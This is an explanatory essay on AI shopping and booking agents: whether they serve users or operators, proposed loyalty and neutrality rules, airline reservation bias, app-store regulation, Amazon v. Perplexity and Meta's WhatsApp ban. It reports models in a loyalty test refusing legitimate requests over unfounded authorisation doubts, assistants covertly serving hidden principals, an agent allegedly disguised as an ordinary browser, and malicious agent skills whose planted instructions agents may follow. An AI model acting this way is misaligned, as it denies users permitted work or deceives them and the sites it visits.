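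Loyalty means acting for the user's interests and giving no weight to the operator's or a payer's. A loyal agent constantly favours some suppliers over others, because its user does. If a traveller can't stand a certain chain, the agent should leave it out, however good its prices are.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish intermediaries who represent one side, as a lawyer does, from go-betweens who deal with both, as a matchmaker does. Loyalty suits a representative and neutrality suits a go-between. An assistant is both at once if it chooses a hotel for a traveller while its operator runs the directory in which hotels compete. Human professions often forbid this combination. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* gives the example of an estate agent, who can't represent both a seller who wants the highest price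 and a buyer who wants the lowest.

### Agents that work for the user

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar expect most successful agents to be "platform agents", controlled by companies that run platforms, or hope to, and designed for those companies' benefit. They propose an alternative, the "agent advocate", which would represent only the user. It could run on the user's device or in an encrypted private cloud, so that the user could see and control what it did with their data. An advocate might collect posts from several social networks into one feed, or detect that a marketplace was overcharging and take the user's business elsewhere.

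Advocates would need help to compete, so the paper proposes open technical standards, competition rules that stop platforms from excluding advocates, and public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own. It calls open models essential because a small company that rents a closed model is vulnerable if the owner changes strategy.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that platform agents will probably be more convenient, that nobody has solved the problem of making an agent reliably loyal, and that a company that starts with an advocate may later find a platform agent more profitable. They reply that there is a spectrum between the two kinds of agent, and that developers should move as far towards advocates as is feasible and safe. This gives regulators a direction but no way to tell when an agent is loyal enough. Kapoor and colleagues also accept that advocates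 would still depend on some matchmaking service, so somebody would still have to keep that service honest.

A user may not know whom an agent serves. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, start from the economists' principal-agent problem, in which one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose work they can't fully observe. An AI agent may also have principals the user can't see, such as the developer, the platform or an advertiser, whom Stocker and Lehr call "shadow principals". *Rise of the KnowMeBots* (2025) uses the term "double agents" for assistants that claim to represent the user while covertly working for others.

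Stocker and Lehr think transparency solves only part of the problem. A user who learns that an advertiser influences the agent can seldom retrain it, and ordinary users can do little more than change their instructions. They also point out that the better an agent serves someone, the more that person trusts it, and the more harm it can do if it later starts to serve someone else's interests instead.

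A June 2026 report by the lawyer Sally Hubbard, summarised in Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, argues that policymakers should require either that agents work for their users or that users understand when an agent works for a corporation. Someone buying an airline ticket, for instance, can't tell whether the agent found the best fare or added a cut for its maker. Among other measures, Hubbard recommends that AI agents doing the work of human agents have fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty that bind lawyers and trustees. She also recommends giving consumers data protections modelled on those that corporate customers already get.

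Disclosure is the weaker of Hubbard's two rules. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, argue that disclosure works only if consumers have the time and skill to evaluate what they read, and an alternative if they dislike it. Consumers may never see the options an agent rejected. A notice that an assistant works for a hotel chain is clear enough on the chain's own website, but a notice on a general assistant that "partners may influence results" doesn't identify which results are affected.

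Genasci Smith and colleagues would therefore place a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, beginning with fields such as health and finance. The companies would have to disclose commercial ties, avoid steering users towards their own products in ways that materially harm those users, and get consent before using data for anything but the task. Some high-stakes actions would also need the user's approval. Existing agency law probably won't impose this duty, because it treats software as a tool of the person using it, and users don't directly control the companies behind the software. Lawsuits alone wouldn't enforce the duty, since each user loses little and seldom finds out.

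The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would require more than disclosure. It would forbid an agent to manage a user's affairs in ways that benefit the agent to the user's detriment, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or depart from the user's directions or reasonable expectations. Users could not waive these protections, even by consent, so an agent covered by the bill couldn't escape its duties by announcing that it worked for somebody else.

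However, the words "to the detriment of the user" leave a gap. If two hotels suit the traveller equally well and one pays a commission, the agent may pick the one that pays, because the traveller loses nothing. Strict loyalty would require the agent to ignore the commission even then. The difference matters because an operator can easily claim that two hotels are equally good when the one paying the commission is slightly worse.

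Models seem able to follow a rule against kickbacks. In Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, a Stanford test with 47 scenarios, models given explicit fiduciary duties obeyed the ban almost perfectly wherever it applied. However, they also turned down legitimate requests, citing doubts about authorisation that nothing in the scenario justified. These models had clear instructions to be loyal, but in a commercial service the operator writes the instructions.

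### Two hard cases

Suppose a shopper tells an agent to buy only union-made clothes. A neutral marketplace must give a non-union factory a fair chance, but the shopper's agent has no such duty. Neutrality doesn't really conflict with loyalty to the shopper if it restricts only the operator's preferences and not the user's. The agent can then check whether union members made each shirt.

The harder problem is that a neutral marketplace may lack the information a loyal agent needs. It could rank shirts impartially by price, rating and delivery time but have no field for union labour. An agent whose shopper wants a union-made shirt would have to look elsewhere or tell the shopper that it couldn't check. It would also have to decide how to treat a factory with union staff but no certificate. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, notes that shoppers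 weigh price and quality against status and ethics, and that an agent may have to infer the balance. This may make an honest mistake hard to tell from self-preferencing. If the agent buys the operator's own-brand shirt because it mistakenly believes the shirt is union-made, the purchase looks the same as one made deliberately to favour the operator. Only a record of what the shopper asked for and what the agent checked could help to distinguish the two.

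An agent may favour a seller because it is safer. Suppose two sellers offer the same camera. One charges €100, but buyers have a 2 per cent chance of losing €1,000 to card fraud, so the expected cost is €120. The other charges €110 with a 0.2 per cent chance of the same loss, so the expected cost is €112. The safer seller is the better choice for most people, but if the shopper asked for the lowest price, a loyal agent should explain the risk and ask before paying more.

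If the safer seller charged €125, its expected cost would be €127 and there would no longer be a case for choosing it. An operator that owned this seller could still justify the choice by putting the rival's fraud risk at 4 per cent, which would raise the rival's expected cost to €140. Neutrality towards suppliers is useful here as a check on loyalty to users. An operator that has to publish its safety test and apply it to its own shop will find it harder to invent a risk.

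A seller with low prices might run software that uses visiting agents to attack strangers' accounts without harming the shopper. An operator should block that seller even if the shopper would prefer the low price. Neither neutrality nor loyalty requires the operator to block it, so a duty of loyalty needs limits, much as a lawyer may not help a client commit fraud. *AI Agents are not ready* warns that the layers of control over an agent can embed safety preferences, as well as commercial ones, that depart from the user's interests. Such a departure can be right, but the operator should have to say that it is protecting others.

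### What happened with airline reservation systems

American regulators had to deal with a similar conflict of interest in the 1980s. Travel agents looked up and booked flights on computer reservation systems, most of which belonged to airlines. American Airlines owned Sabre and United owned Apollo. *Distribution at American Airlines (A)*, a business case study, reports that the first 200 Sabre installations brought American $20.1 million a year in extra passenger revenue, a 500 per cent return.

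By the time reservation systems were first regulated, travel agents accounted for 60 per cent of airline revenue and made 90 per cent of those sales through such a system, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Reply Comments of the Department of Justice* (2003). Airlines owned five of the six systems in 1984, and these airlines listed their own flights above their rivals'. The court opinion in *United Air Lines, Inc* describes a screen with room for eight flights, on which bias could push a more convenient flight to the next screen. The travel agent might not bother to press the button to see it.

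A 1981 Sabre study found that more than half of sales came from the first line of the flight list and almost 92 per cent from the first screen. These figures overstate the effect of a flight's position, since a fair list would also tend to put the most convenient flight first. A 1983 analysis for United gives a better indication. It estimated that United's revenue from a travel agency would be 13 per cent higher if the agency used Apollo instead of another airline's system, though not all of that came from the order of the list.

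Owners also used subtler methods. The U.S. Department of Justice reported that they often loaded their own fare cuts first and their own fare increases last, and in extreme cases deleted rivals' sale fares. They also charged direct competitors higher fees than other airlines.

Competition between the systems didn't protect the airlines that had to use them. Most travel agencies used only one system, so an airline that wanted an agency's customers had to appear on that agency's system. The systems competed hard for agencies, and by 2003 were paying them $1.00 to $1.50 per booking, funded partly by the high fees they charged airlines. If each traveller sticks to one assistant, AI operators could likewise compete fiercely for users while hotels have little choice but to pay.

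The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, banned display bias in November 1984. Its rules also required owners to charge airlines non-discriminatory booking fees and to share the data their systems produced. United challenged the rules in court and lost.

The evidence on what the ban achieved is mixed. The Justice Department concluded in 2003 that the rules against bias had met their goals without serious enforcement problems or harmful side effects. In GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986), an early review by Congress's audit office, rival airlines still complained of biased screens. Their consultants assumed that the ban had removed half of the owners' extra revenue, while United said it had removed all of it. GAO found both figures arbitrary and had too little data to produce its own.

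The owners also found other ways to profit from their position. When American and United had to charge every airline the same booking fee, they chose one that raised some airlines' fees by several hundred per cent and lowered others'. A later GAO report found that the owner's flights could still be easier and more reliable to book, because the reservation system shared hardware and software with the owner's internal one. In 1988, Sabre handled 87.3 per cent of bookings in Dallas, where American had a hub. The ban apparently ended the most visible bias but left the owners with much of their power.

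A display rule about stops looks neutral because it applies regardless of who owns the plane, but it helps whichever airline has more flights of the favoured kind. System owners were accused of gaining from a change in how screens displayed single-plane flights, which may stop on the way but don't require a change of aircraft. The Department of Transportation, which had taken over from the board, later adopted further display rules in *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997).

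By 2003 the case for regulation had weakened. US airlines had sold or were selling their reservation systems, so the companies running the systems had less reason to favour any one airline, and airlines could sell directly on the internet. The Justice Department also thought the rules meant to reduce the systems' market power, such as limits on their contracts with travel agencies, had failed and might be costing consumers money. It still wanted to keep the ban on display bias because it expected the bias to return without the ban.

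The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) ended most of the rules that January and kept the ban on display bias only until 31 July. Business Travel News' *GDSs Rework Pricing As DOT Discards Regulations* (2004) reported that travel management companies were warning corporate buyers to watch for bias. In 2016 the department's *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections III* banned undisclosed bias in the flight search results of airlines and ticket agents. This was a narrower kind of neutrality, since it allowed bias that the seller disclosed. The rule suggests that officials still saw a risk, but it doesn't show how much bias followed the repeal.

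The argument from divestiture doesn't apply to AI, because Google and OpenAI own services that compete with their suppliers and show no sign of selling them. Neutrality would also be harder to enforce. A rival airline could see where its flights were listed on a Sabre screen and complain, but an assistant gives each user a different answer in a private conversation.

### Neutrality rules for AI model providers

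Many suppliers are also an AI company's customers, because they build their products on its model. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, propose barring model providers from unreasonably discriminating between similarly situated customers in price, speed, access or quality. The provider's own applications would count as customers. Their sample bill borrows its main clause from the Communications Act of 1934, which applied it to telephone companies. The bill would also ban fees for switching models, priority for affiliates when computing power is scarce, and the use of a customer's private business data to compete with that customer. Providers could still charge more for faster service and refuse customers for security or legal reasons.

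Their main example is Windsurf, a coding tool that relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would cut off direct access to some Claude models. An Anthropic spokesperson cited the need to save capacity for lasting partnerships, and co-founder Jared Kaplan said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Anthropic also sold a competing tool, Claude Code. OpenAI's purchase never went through.

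Ramzanali and Rajan conclude that their rule would have stopped Anthropic. That is probably what they intend, but Anthropic could argue that a customer about to join its chief rival isn't "similarly situated" to the others. The rule's effect would depend largely on how a regulator or court interpreted that phrase. The sample bill also has no size threshold, so a start-up with one small model would have the same duties as Google.

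*To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, makes the same case to a wider audience. It compares models to railways and telephone networks, which had to serve competitors on equal terms. The comparison is imperfect because a town often had one railway, while an application can switch between several models, as Windsurf's users could. Still, switching takes time, and a tool whose customers want Claude may lose them within the five days that Windsurf got.

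The proposal would do little for a hotel that sells through ChatGPT. The hotel isn't buying access to a model, so a rule about how OpenAI treats its model customers wouldn't clearly cover how ChatGPT ranks rooms.

Warner's bill comes closer, but it mainly protects agents and their users. The June draft covers platforms with more than 50 million American customers, including providers of AI services. They would have to let users send in agents of their choice, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A platform with its own agent would have to give competing agents a functionally equivalent interface. Fees would have to be proportionate to the cost and risk of providing access. None of these rules governs how a platform ranks merchants, though a loyal agent could ignore the platform's ranking and do its own search.

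Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and it was pending in the Senate Commerce Committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it. The firm notes that the bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority. Goodman doubts that the technology exists to verify an agent's loyalty, since there are not yet reliable records of why an agent acted as it did. She adds that the Federal Trade Commission, which would enforce the bill, has become less independent of the president.

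### Objections to neutrality rules

Critics rightly point out that no ranking has neutral results, because somebody has to come first and every criterion helps some suppliers. Sorting hotels by price favours cheap ones, and sorting by distance favours central ones. But a rule can forbid particular reasons for a ranking without defining the perfect list. A regulator could test for direct favouritism by changing the listed owner of the operator's hotel in a test copy of the catalogue and checking whether its rank changed. The test would miss a criterion that happened to suit the operator, as in the dispute over single-plane flights, so the regulator would have to judge whether such a criterion served users.

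Integration is a stronger objection, because users often benefit when one company's products work together. An assistant that already has access to someone's calendar can book a flight that fits around their meetings. The airlines' own flights were more reliable to book partly because the computers were connected. A ban on self-preferencing shouldn't stop an assistant from counting better integration as an advantage of its operator's service. Choosing that service is consistent with loyalty if it is the best option when only the user's benefit counts.

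The operator often decides which services get a good connection. Warner's requirement of functional equivalence addresses this problem by giving rivals a comparable interface, though this takes engineering work and somewhat weakens security. A company may also have less reason to build the connection in the first place. That loss of incentive is probably small when the connection is easy to share, as with a calendar the user wants to open to another agent.

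The last objection is that rules prevent designs from changing. The Justice Department's review partly supports this, since the airline rules on contracts and participation did little good and may have created inefficiencies. The rule on equal fees stopped owners from singling out rivals but did not stop high fees. The International Center for Law & Economics, which is generally sceptical of AI regulation, recommends regular reviews and expiry dates for AI rules. That seems sensible for detailed technical requirements, but automatic expiry can also end useful rules. The airline ban on display bias lapsed although the Justice Department thought it was working and still needed.

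Bans on particular conduct should stay useful longer than rules about a particular design. A ban on ranking a flight higher because you own the airline makes as much sense for an AI agent as it did for a screen with eight lines. The Justice Department had also favoured a simpler remedy, which would have barred reservation systems from charging airlines and made them recover their costs from travel agents. An airline could then no longer have paid a system to disadvantage its rivals. The equivalent for AI would be agents that only their users pay for. This would remove the payments from the routing example without anyone having to inspect the ranking, but an operator that owned a hotel would still have a reason to favour that hotel. Many people would also have to pay for assistants they now use for free.

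## Admission and exclusion: lessons from app stores

Neutrality and loyalty matter little to a supplier the operator has refused to admit. Apple and Google have decided for well over a decade which apps phone users can easily get. Courts and regulators have tried several ways to limit that power, and the results give some idea of what similar rules could do for agents.

### What the rules changed

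Apple reviews each app before it enters the App Store and can remove it later. It has usually taken 30 per cent of digital sales, or 15 per cent from small developers. For years it also had an anti-steering rule, which stopped apps from telling users that a subscription cost less on the developer's own website. Apple also controls which phone functions, such as the payment chip, outside apps can use.

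The EU's Digital Markets Act addresses these powers separately. It applies to gatekeepers, companies that the European Commission has designated because businesses depend on them to reach users.

| Article | Operator's power | What a gatekeeper must do |
|---|---|---|
| 5(4) | Bans on steering users elsewhere | Let businesses promote outside offers to their customers and sell to them there, free of charge |
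| 6(4) | Control over installation | Allow apps and app stores from other sources, subject to necessary and proportionate security measures |
| 6(7) | Access to device functions | Give outside services the same access to the phone's features as its own services get, free of charge |
| 6(12) | Terms of admission | Publish fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions for its app store, with a way to settle disputes out of court |

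None of these articles sets a commission. When Apple opened the iPhone to other app stores in the EU in 2024, it lowered its commission rates for developers who accepted new terms, but added a fee of €0.50 for each first annual installation above one million. Under the first version of these terms, the developer of an app with 3 million such installations owed €1 million a year, however little the app earned. A developer with a popular, low-priced app could therefore lose money by accepting the terms that allowed it to distribute outside the App Store.

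In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for breaching Article 5(4). Apple then relaxed its restrictions on links but kept charging percentage fees on the resulting sales. Several rival stores opened, including AltStore PAL and the Epic Games Store. Another, Setapp Mobile, closed in February 2026, and its owner blamed Apple's complex and changing business terms.

Lower fees have not clearly led to lower prices. A study that Apple commissioned from the consultancy Analysis Group in 2025 found that developers kept or raised their prices on about nine in ten products after their commissions fell. Apple had an interest in that result, and developers may need time to adjust their prices. Still, developers have no obligation to pass on the saving, and will probably do so only if competitors force them to.

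American courts took up Apple's steering ban in a lawsuit by Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected most of Epic's claims but ordered Apple to let developers link to other ways of paying. When the order took effect in 2024, Apple allowed the links but charged 27 per cent on purchases made through them. On a $10 purchase, the developer saved 30 cents on Apple's usual commission but had to pay a card processor, whose fee could easily be more than that.

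The judge held Apple in contempt in April 2025 and banned any commission on these purchases. Spotify and Amazon's Kindle soon added links in their iPhone apps. In December 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding but rejected the blanket ban on commissions. It sent the case back so the lower court could consider what Apple may charge.

In both places Apple kept much of its position by charging fees for what it could no longer exclude. It accepted rival stores but charged for installations, and it accepted links but charged for the sales made through them. An AI operator has even more ways to keep its position after it loses the power to exclude. If a law made OpenAI admit plugins that sell subscriptions, OpenAI could admit them all but rarely recommend any of them.

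### Amazon v. Perplexity

An app developer has to wait for Apple's approval, but an agent in a user's browser can enter an online shop through the user's own account. The shop must then find a way to keep the agent out, as Amazon tried to do with the law against computer hacking.

Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon from a user's account. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and limit them to the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon alleged that Comet ignored both rules and that Amazon could not tell the Assistant's activity from a person's. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's further claim that the companies agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping, and that Perplexity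 later resumed it by disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports Perplexity's reply that Amazon wanted to suppress an AI product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted by Search Engine Journal. On this view, the agent needed consent from both the customer and Amazon. The order barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and required the company to delete customer data it had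 collected there. But the Ninth Circuit paused the order on 17 March, before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. The federal law punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, so the court first had to decide who had accessed Amazon's. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out the technical account on which Judge Milan Smith's opinion relies:

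1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the user's browser.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help. It also held that the Assistant itself could not be what accesses Amazon, because the law applies to persons and "however advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool".

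Amazon had relied on an earlier case in which Facebook defeated Power Ventures, a company that gathered users' social media accounts in one place. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court found the systems worked differently, because Power Ventures' own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine.

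The court had another reason for a narrow reading. The statute creates both civil and criminal liability, and under the rule of lenity, courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes the court's concern that Amazon's interpretation could make shoppers themselves criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access. The claim under Californian law also failed, because that law too depends on which person accesses the computer or causes the access.

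Amazon also had to show that it would suffer harm that money could not later repair. It argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, which the court found weak and abstract. The court also found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing. Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

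Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review and that the ruling might dominate an area with little case law (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, and the lawsuit continues in the district court.

A subheading in Rijo's article describes agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar", which overstates the ruling. The court decided only that Amazon would probably lose under two statutes against an agent built in one particular way. It did not decide claims in contract or tort. Wilson Sonsini mentions trespass to chattels (interference with property, here Amazon's servers), interference with contracts, and the federal law against circumventing digital locks.

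An agent's technical design could also change the legal result. Some agents run on their maker's servers, which contact the shop directly, and the court left open whether the makers of these agents would be liable. Two shoppers could therefore give their agents the same instruction and receive the same parcel, while only one of the two AI companies had broken the law. That would be an odd way to separate good agents from bad ones, but the court was interpreting a hacking statute, and a legislature could choose a more sensible test.

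The decision also doesn't oblige Amazon to admit anybody. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes a footnote in which the court says that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's analysis, asks whether Amazon could now pursue the users. Amazon might not need to sue, because many customers would probably stop using outside agents if it threatened to close their accounts, whatever the law said about Perplexity.

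### Meta and the assistants on WhatsApp

European competition law can go further and order an operator to let a rival in. Until 15 October 2025, people could message ChatGPT on WhatsApp much as they would message a friend. That day Meta, which owns WhatsApp, banned other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the interface that businesses use to connect to WhatsApp, but kept its own assistant.

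In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend its ban on rival AI assistants on WhatsApp in Italy during the authority's investigation, and the European Commission opened a case covering the rest of the European Economic Area. Meta readmitted its rivals for a fee in March 2026. In April, the Commission objected that the fee appeared to have the same effect as the ban and extended its case to Italy, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026). Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reports that Meta offered one month of free access in May.

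The Commission was not satisfied and ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access, within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 9 June 2026). Such an order requires an apparent breach of competition law and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The Commission found that WhatsApp appeared to be dominant in consumer messaging, and that Meta appeared to have abused this position by closing an interface it had built for outside businesses and previously left open to these assistants. Meta risks a fine of up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover if it disobeys.

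The Commission has used this power only once before under its present rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Even with this power, almost eight months passed between the ban and the order. A small assistant that relied on WhatsApp to reach its customers might not have survived that long.

Meta complains that OpenAI and other very large companies now get a paid product for free at the expense of the European firms that pay for it. It has a point about who benefits, since the order covers OpenAI as well as start-ups. By restoring the earlier terms, the Commission avoided working out a fair price. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called Meta's fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" but gave no details. Assistant providers therefore have access for now but don't know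 what Meta may charge them later. As with Apple's links, the dispute over admission has become a dispute over the fee.

The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, and Ribera (2026) said she hoped to decide the case before then. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend the order, but the EU courts can suspend such orders, as they did in 2001 with the interim measures the Commission had imposed on the data company IMS Health. The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises it as rejecting Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified keeping them out, and that the fees had restored meaningful access. The Commission has yet to decide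 whether Meta broke the law.

Access to phone features is a separate dispute. On 16 July 2026 the Commission specified how Google must give competing assistants equal access to features of Android phones under the Digital Markets Act. Google has until 1 August 2027 to carry out most of the measures, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. The decision applies the app-store rule on device functions to assistants, and it could matter a great deal to a company whose assistant works well but lacks the access Gemini has.

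### Security as a reason to exclude

Amazon and Meta both gave technical reasons for exclusion, but the authorities that examined those reasons found them unconvincing. Operators do have a real security problem. An agent extension can contain instructions as well as code, and the agent may follow those instructions while it has access to the user's files and passwords.

ClawHub, a public registry of "skills" for the open-source agent OpenClaw, shows how many malicious skills an open registry can admit. Koi Security audited 2,857 skills there in early 2026 and judged 341 of them (12 per cent) malicious. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, an academic study from the same period, found a far lower rate. It examined 98,380 skills from two community registries and confirmed 157 (0.16 per cent) as malicious by checking how they behaved.

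A user who installed ten skills at random would have about a 72 per cent chance of getting at least one malicious skill at Koi's rate, and a 1.6 per cent chance at the academic study's rate. Real users don't install at random, so neither number is a forecast. The two studies also counted differently. Koi examined one registry during an attack, and 335 of its 341 cases apparently came from a single campaign. The academic study required evidence of harmful behaviour, so it would miss any that its tests failed to trigger. Even the lower rate is too high for software that may hold the credentials to someone's bank account.

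These findings support excluding malicious publishers much better than they support excluding competitors. In the academic study, one actor was responsible for 54 per cent of the confirmed cases, so checking publishers' identities and removing repeat offenders should prevent a large share of the harm. Reviewing code and limiting what an extension can access should help too. None of these measures requires an operator to exclude honest rivals. A malicious skill in a registry is also quite different from ChatGPT answering messages on WhatsApp, so the rate of malicious skills is weak evidence of how dangerous ChatGPT is there.

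Article 6(4) of the EU's Digital Markets Act deals fairly well with the risks that outside apps pose to phones. A gatekeeper may protect the device, but its measures must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and it must justify them. A similar rule for agents could require an operator that excludes one to say which risk it found and, except in an emergency, to give the supplier a chance to fix it first.

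### Why large platforms may resist agents anyway

A platform may have strong reasons to exclude agents even when they are safe. *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (Lin, Zhu et al., 2025) argues that the largest platforms make money from attention. Google sells places next to search results, and Amazon sells prominent positions to merchants. When an agent finds and buys a product, its user has little reason to look at these paid placements. The agent also collects the data on what the user wanted, and its maker may eventually sell prominent positions itself.

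Lin and colleagues consider three responses. A platform can build its own agent, but Amazon's agent shops only on Amazon, and a traveller may want one agent to arrange the flight, hotel and taxi. A platform can restrict or charge for access to its software interfaces, but that doesn't stop agents that click through the ordinary website as a person would. The remaining option is to disrupt agents, for example with page elements that confuse them without bothering a human. Lin and colleagues predict such tactics but do not endorse them.

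The dispute over Comet fits this account closely. Amazon had its own shopping assistant, it couldn't reliably distinguish Comet from a person, and it went to court after its technical blocks failed. *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (Boulos, 2025) also describes how Amazon blocked ChatGPT and how Salesforce changed its terms to stop companies such as the AI search firm Glean from using data from Slack, its workplace chat service. Boulos wants people to have a legal right to access the systems they depend on through whatever tool they use. He works for Imbue, a company that builds tools for AI agents and would benefit from such a right.

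"Compelled" is too strong, however, because Google depends on advertising more than almost any company and still launched a protocol that lets agents buy from shops. A platform can also earn from agents by charging for sales, and one that blocks them may lose customers to a shop that doesn't. The paper cites the fall in Google's share of the search market below 90 per cent as evidence that agents are already a threat, but a change that small could have many causes. The argument does establish that a platform with advertising to protect has a motive to exclude agents, so when such a platform says it is excluding one for safety, somebody else should check the claim.

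### Delegation rights

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose a delegation right, which is a user's authority to choose software to do what the user is allowed to do in their own account. This is narrower than a right for outside companies to enter a platform. The user can revoke the delegation, and the agent acts in the user's name and can't do anything the user couldn't do by hand. The right wouldn't cover bypassing security controls, ignoring rate limits, or general scraping.

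The paper compares three arrangements. Under platform control, the platform may refuse any automated agent. Under user control, the user's choice prevails. Under certified delegation, the platform must accept an agent that meets verifiable standards for matters such as authorisation, security and record-keeping, but may refuse one that doesn't. The platform therefore cannot refuse a certified agent merely for being automated.

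The economic argument is that a platform's power to exclude agents can discourage investment in them. Once an agent company has paid to adapt its product to a platform, the platform can demand a large share of the gains by threatening to block the agent. An orchestrator has the same kind of leverage over a supplier that has adapted to its ranking. A company that expects such demands may never build the agent, a problem economists call hold-up.

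Zhang and Xu divide the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. In an invented example, a user, an agent company and a platform can together create a benefit of 120. Building the agent costs 45, and the agent exposes other people to expected losses of 30 unless the company spends another 5 on safety.

With platform control, nobody gains anything until all three parties take part. Each party is the last to join in a third of the possible orders and adds 120 when it does, so each receives 40. The agent company would lose 5 by building, so it doesn't.

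Suppose that, with user control, the user and the agent could create 90 without the platform's cooperation. The platform then adds only 30, and only when it joins last, so it receives 10. The other two split the remaining 110 and get 55 each. The company now builds the agent and earns 10. It doesn't spend the extra 5 on safety, because the losses fall on others.

| Arrangement | Agent company's profit | Loss to others | Total benefit after all costs |
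|---|---|---|---|
| Platform control | 0 (doesn't build) | 0 | 0 |
| User control | 10 | 30 | 45 |
| Certified delegation | 5 | 0 | 70 |

Certification makes the safety spending a condition of access, and the company accepts because it still earns 5. But if compliance cost 12 instead of 5, the company would lose 2 and stay away, and the platform would be as closed as before. So it matters who writes the standard. A platform that could add requirements at will would regain its veto, and large agent companies might also welcome expensive tests that smaller rivals couldn't afford.

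Zhang and Xu say that their simulations are also illustrations, not estimates of what would happen at Amazon. They do not claim that certification suits every platform equally well. Platform control is more attractive where an agent could expose other people's private information, as it might on a social network, than where it mainly helps someone shop.

The Ninth Circuit's decision incidentally gives users part of this right. It treats the user as the one who accesses the account, but it attaches no safety conditions and doesn't limit Amazon's contractual powers. Under certified delegation, Amazon would have to accept a qualifying version of Comet, and Comet would probably have to stop presenting itself as an ordinary browser. That seems better for both sides than the current arrangement. But the right wouldn't help the assistants on WhatsApp, because they offer their own service there and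 don't operate the user's account.

### Why admission is worth less to an agent's supplier

App-store rules are based on the assumption that an app's main obstacle is getting onto the phone. Once someone has installed a hotel's app, its icon stays on the screen and they can open it directly, without Apple taking part in the choice of hotel. In an assistant, the orchestrator usually chooses again for every request, so an operator can fully respect a hotel's right to be admitted and still never send it a guest.

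The four duties in the Digital Markets Act carry over unevenly for this reason. (Whether the Act already covers AI assistants is a separate legal question.) Equal access to device functions carries over best, because a rival assistant needs the phone's features much as Gemini does. But this duty mainly helps competing operators, and it helps a hotel only if the competition gives the hotel another way to find guests.

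Fair, published conditions of admission would help a developer whom OpenAI had refused without good reason, but they would do less for one whose approved app nobody sees. A right to open rival marketplaces has a similar weakness, since a marketplace of good agents is of little use if the orchestrator never searches it. Phone users can open a rival store themselves, but users of an assistant would need to be able to tell the orchestrator which marketplaces to search.

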